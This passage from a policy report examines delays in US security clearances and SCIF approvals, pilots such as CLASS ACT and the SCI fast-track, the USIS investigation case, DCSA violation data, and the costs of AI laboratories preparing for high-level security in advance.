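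The risk is that some early starters will later fail. About 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, so if 1,000 engineers started early and the first checks caught nobody, roughly 20 would work for months before officials refused them. The first checks would catch some of those 20, such as people with criminal records, but would be more likely to miss problems that come out only in interviews. The council's metrics cover how quickly agencies make preliminary decisions, but not how many early starters later fail, which would be the best measure of the risk.

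An employer can reduce the risk from people who start before they are fully cleared by restricting what they may do. If Joan Petrie had an interim clearance, Larkfield could require a fully cleared colleague to accompany her in the data hall. But an interim top secret clearance may not save much time. MITRE puts the wait at about 180 days under the Pentagon's programme for temporary access, only two months less than contractors' average for a full clearance.

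### The wait for SCI access

An Air Force pilot program cut the processing time for SCI access by 60–80%, but it covers only one part of the service. The program saves working time worth about $100 million a year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's minutes.

The employees already have their clearances, so the pilot probably gives up little security. But the evidence for the savings is weak, because Spinnanger did not give the number of people involved or the original waiting time. If an hour of a contractor's time costs $150, savings of $100 million would equal about 670,000 hours, or two-thirds of the million hours that an industry estimate says contractors lose in total. Either the pilot saves less than the Air Force believes or the industry estimate is too low. Spinnanger is looking for money to expand the pilot, which should produce better data.

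Companies could also give the final SCI briefing themselves. A July 2023 Pentagon memo allows government security officers to delegate the task, but contractors told MITRE that many officers refuse. MITRE estimates that delegation could save 100,000 hours a year, although it had to guess how many people need the briefing. The government would still decide who gets access, so the main risk is that a company's security officer, who has an interest in getting colleagues started quickly, gives a careless briefing.

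### Clearing companies before they have a contract

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, opened a 36-month pilot called CLASS ACT. It sponsors companies for a facility clearance before they have a contract that requires one, according to Holland & Knight's *The Pentagon's New Program To Help Companies Obtain A Facility Security Clearance* (2026). This could spare newcomers the search for a sponsor.

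The pilot's first round was for companies that make equipment to counter unmanned systems at sea, and for firms that invest in such technology. An AI cloud company like Larkfield would not have qualified. The pilot relaxes the requirement that a company already have classified work, but it doesn't lower the standard of trustworthiness, because DCSA still reviews each company's owners and managers.

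That requirement limits how many people know a secret. Under CLASS ACT, some companies may learn about military weaknesses and never win a contract to fix them. They will also add to DCSA's queue and to the number of companies it supervises. Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026) describes the argument in favour, that a company can't adapt its technology to a problem it isn't allowed to hear about.

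MITRE proposes a narrower version that would raise the level of the Pentagon's temporary access programme from secret to top secret. A few experts from each uncleared company could read classified calls for bids for a limited time, and the company would get a sponsor only if the agency shortlisted it. This would expose fewer secrets than clearing whole companies in advance.

### Building to the standard in advance

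Private AI laboratories could prepare for strict security before they need it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the SL5 Task Force wants them to be able to activate Level 5 protection within six months of deciding to. A laboratory could then work under lighter rules until its models became capable enough to justify the full rules.

Much of the preparation can't wait for that decision:

- **Buildings.** The laboratory has to plan the walls, shielding and secure entrances before construction, or tear out finished work later.
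- **Chips.** A laboratory can't add security features to chips that manufacturers have already designed.
- **Other hardware.** Encryption devices and shielded racks have to be on site, and suppliers need vetting before the laboratory orders from them.
- **Staff.** The laboratory needs vetted custodians and a security team that has practised the procedures. If it wanted government clearances for them, six months would not be enough at current speeds.

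If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will more than triple in the six months between the decision and full protection. A laboratory would therefore have to decide well before its models reached the dangerous level.

If the laboratory never activates the protection, its investors have paid for shielding and hardware they didn't need. Suppose the preparation costs $200 million, and adding the same protection later would cost $800 million, including lost computing time. If the laboratory sees a 20% chance of needing the protection, waiting costs $160 million on average, which is less than preparing now. But if the delay would also let a thief get the model and cause $400 million of harm to other people, the average cost of waiting rises to $240 million. Building early is then better for society, although waiting is still cheaper for the laboratory.

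This gap is the main argument for public money. Gekker and colleagues recommend that government and AI companies jointly invest in security that no company can justify commercially. Several of them work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations, a conflict the paper discloses. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias. With a subsidy, taxpayers would share the loss if nobody ever activated the protection, though a well-built hall would still help against ordinary criminals.

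Contractors have less freedom to start building early, because an official must approve the security plan for a SCIF before the company awards the construction contract. MITRE recommends that government programmes plan SCIFs earlier and consult the accreditors before choosing a contractor. This would save time without skipping any inspection.

### The USIS case

USIS was a private company that carried out background investigations for the Office of Personnel Management, which was in charge of most such investigations before DCSA. Blake Percival, a former manager, sued USIS on the government's behalf in 2011, and the Justice Department later joined the case, *United States ex rel. Percival v. U.S. Investigations Services*.

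In its January 2014 complaint, the department accused USIS of passing on at least 665,000 investigations as complete when they were not. This was about 40% of the company's cases between March 2008 and September 2012. Staff allegedly called the practice "dumping" or "flushing" and used it to meet revenue targets.

The contract required USIS to review the quality of every investigator's report, and the department alleged that the company released cases without reviewing all the reports in them. Many of these "incomplete investigations" may therefore have been sound. In August 2015 USIS and its parent company settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said the government owed them, and no court decided whether the accusation was true.

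If the allegations were true, the published times looked better because work had been left undone. The same could happen with any remedy that rewards officials or companies for closing cases quickly. One safeguard is to have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of closed cases and publish the error rate next to the average time. The sample does not need to be large. If reviewers found errors in 5% of 400 cases, the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 7%.

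### Recent security violations

The government has better data on security violations at contractors. DCSA oversees an estimated 90–95% of US classified contracts, according to GAO. Collins reports that DCSA recorded 815 violations in fiscal 2025, when it carried out more than 4,600 security reviews. Nearly 60% of the violations were data spills onto unclassified systems, and 11.5% involved improper storage. DCSA also had 1,032 unresolved weaknesses on record in September 2025.

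Most data spills are probably mistakes by people who already have clearances. A longer background investigation would do little to prevent them, whereas training and monitoring might. This supports Spinnanger's view that DCSA spends too much of its effort before work begins and too little on supervising it afterwards.

Self-approval began after fiscal 2025 ended, so that year's figures provide a baseline. Improper storage accounted for about 94 violations. If that number rises sharply in fiscal 2026 and DCSA carries out a similar number of reviews, self-approved storage areas would be an obvious place to look for the cause. The figures don't separate sites that DCSA approved quickly from the rest, so they can't show whether faster approvals cause more violations.

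### Relax the rules, apply them better or slow down

Some contractors think the rules are out of date. In March, their representatives on the programme's advisory committee announced that they would use AI to review the whole rulebook and might suggest anything from minor changes to a completely new programme. One rule contractors would like to relax, according to MITRE, requires them to replace an older type of approved safe by October 2028, even if it works well and stands inside a guarded SCIF. The industry expects this to cost hundreds of millions of dollars and says the government has not clearly explained the threat. Contractors would rather spend the money on more serious risks, though officials may have classified reasons for the rule.

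MITRE mostly blames the delays on how officials apply the rules, and concluded that gaps in law or basic policy are rarely the cause. For example, policy allowed self-approval of storage areas and company-run SCI briefings, but officials did not. DCSA's acting director, Justin Overbaugh, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that burdensome processes were holding back a talented workforce, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. The agency's new computer system for background checks was due in 2019, and DCSA now expects to finish it in 2027 or fiscal 2028.

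This diagnosis suits the Pentagon office that paid for MITRE's study, because that office writes much of the policy and DCSA carries it out. But some obstacles come from the rules themselves, such as the secret-level limit on temporary access. At the March meeting, Charles Sowell, an industry representative, told Spinnanger that contractors want flexibility in writing, because a flexible reading of the rules lasts only while the officials who favour it stay in their jobs.

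Others would slow the deployment of AI until security catches up. Gekker and colleagues find that the gap between AI adoption and security is growing. They call for investment rather than a pause, but their finding also supports waiting. The case for waiting is strongest where a mistake is permanent. The government can withdraw a clearance or close a badly built room, but it can't recover stolen model weights. The case is also strong where officials can't measure the risk they are accepting, such as the risk that someone has planted hidden behaviour in a model.

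Slow approvals can also weaken security, because people find ways around them. Leonard Moss, who speaks for contractors on computer systems, told the March meeting that some contractors now use portable kits to reach the Pentagon's secret network from home. The kits are cheaper and faster to get than an ordinary connection. Moss would much rather have those employees work inside his company's building, but the approval rules make the kits difficult to use there.
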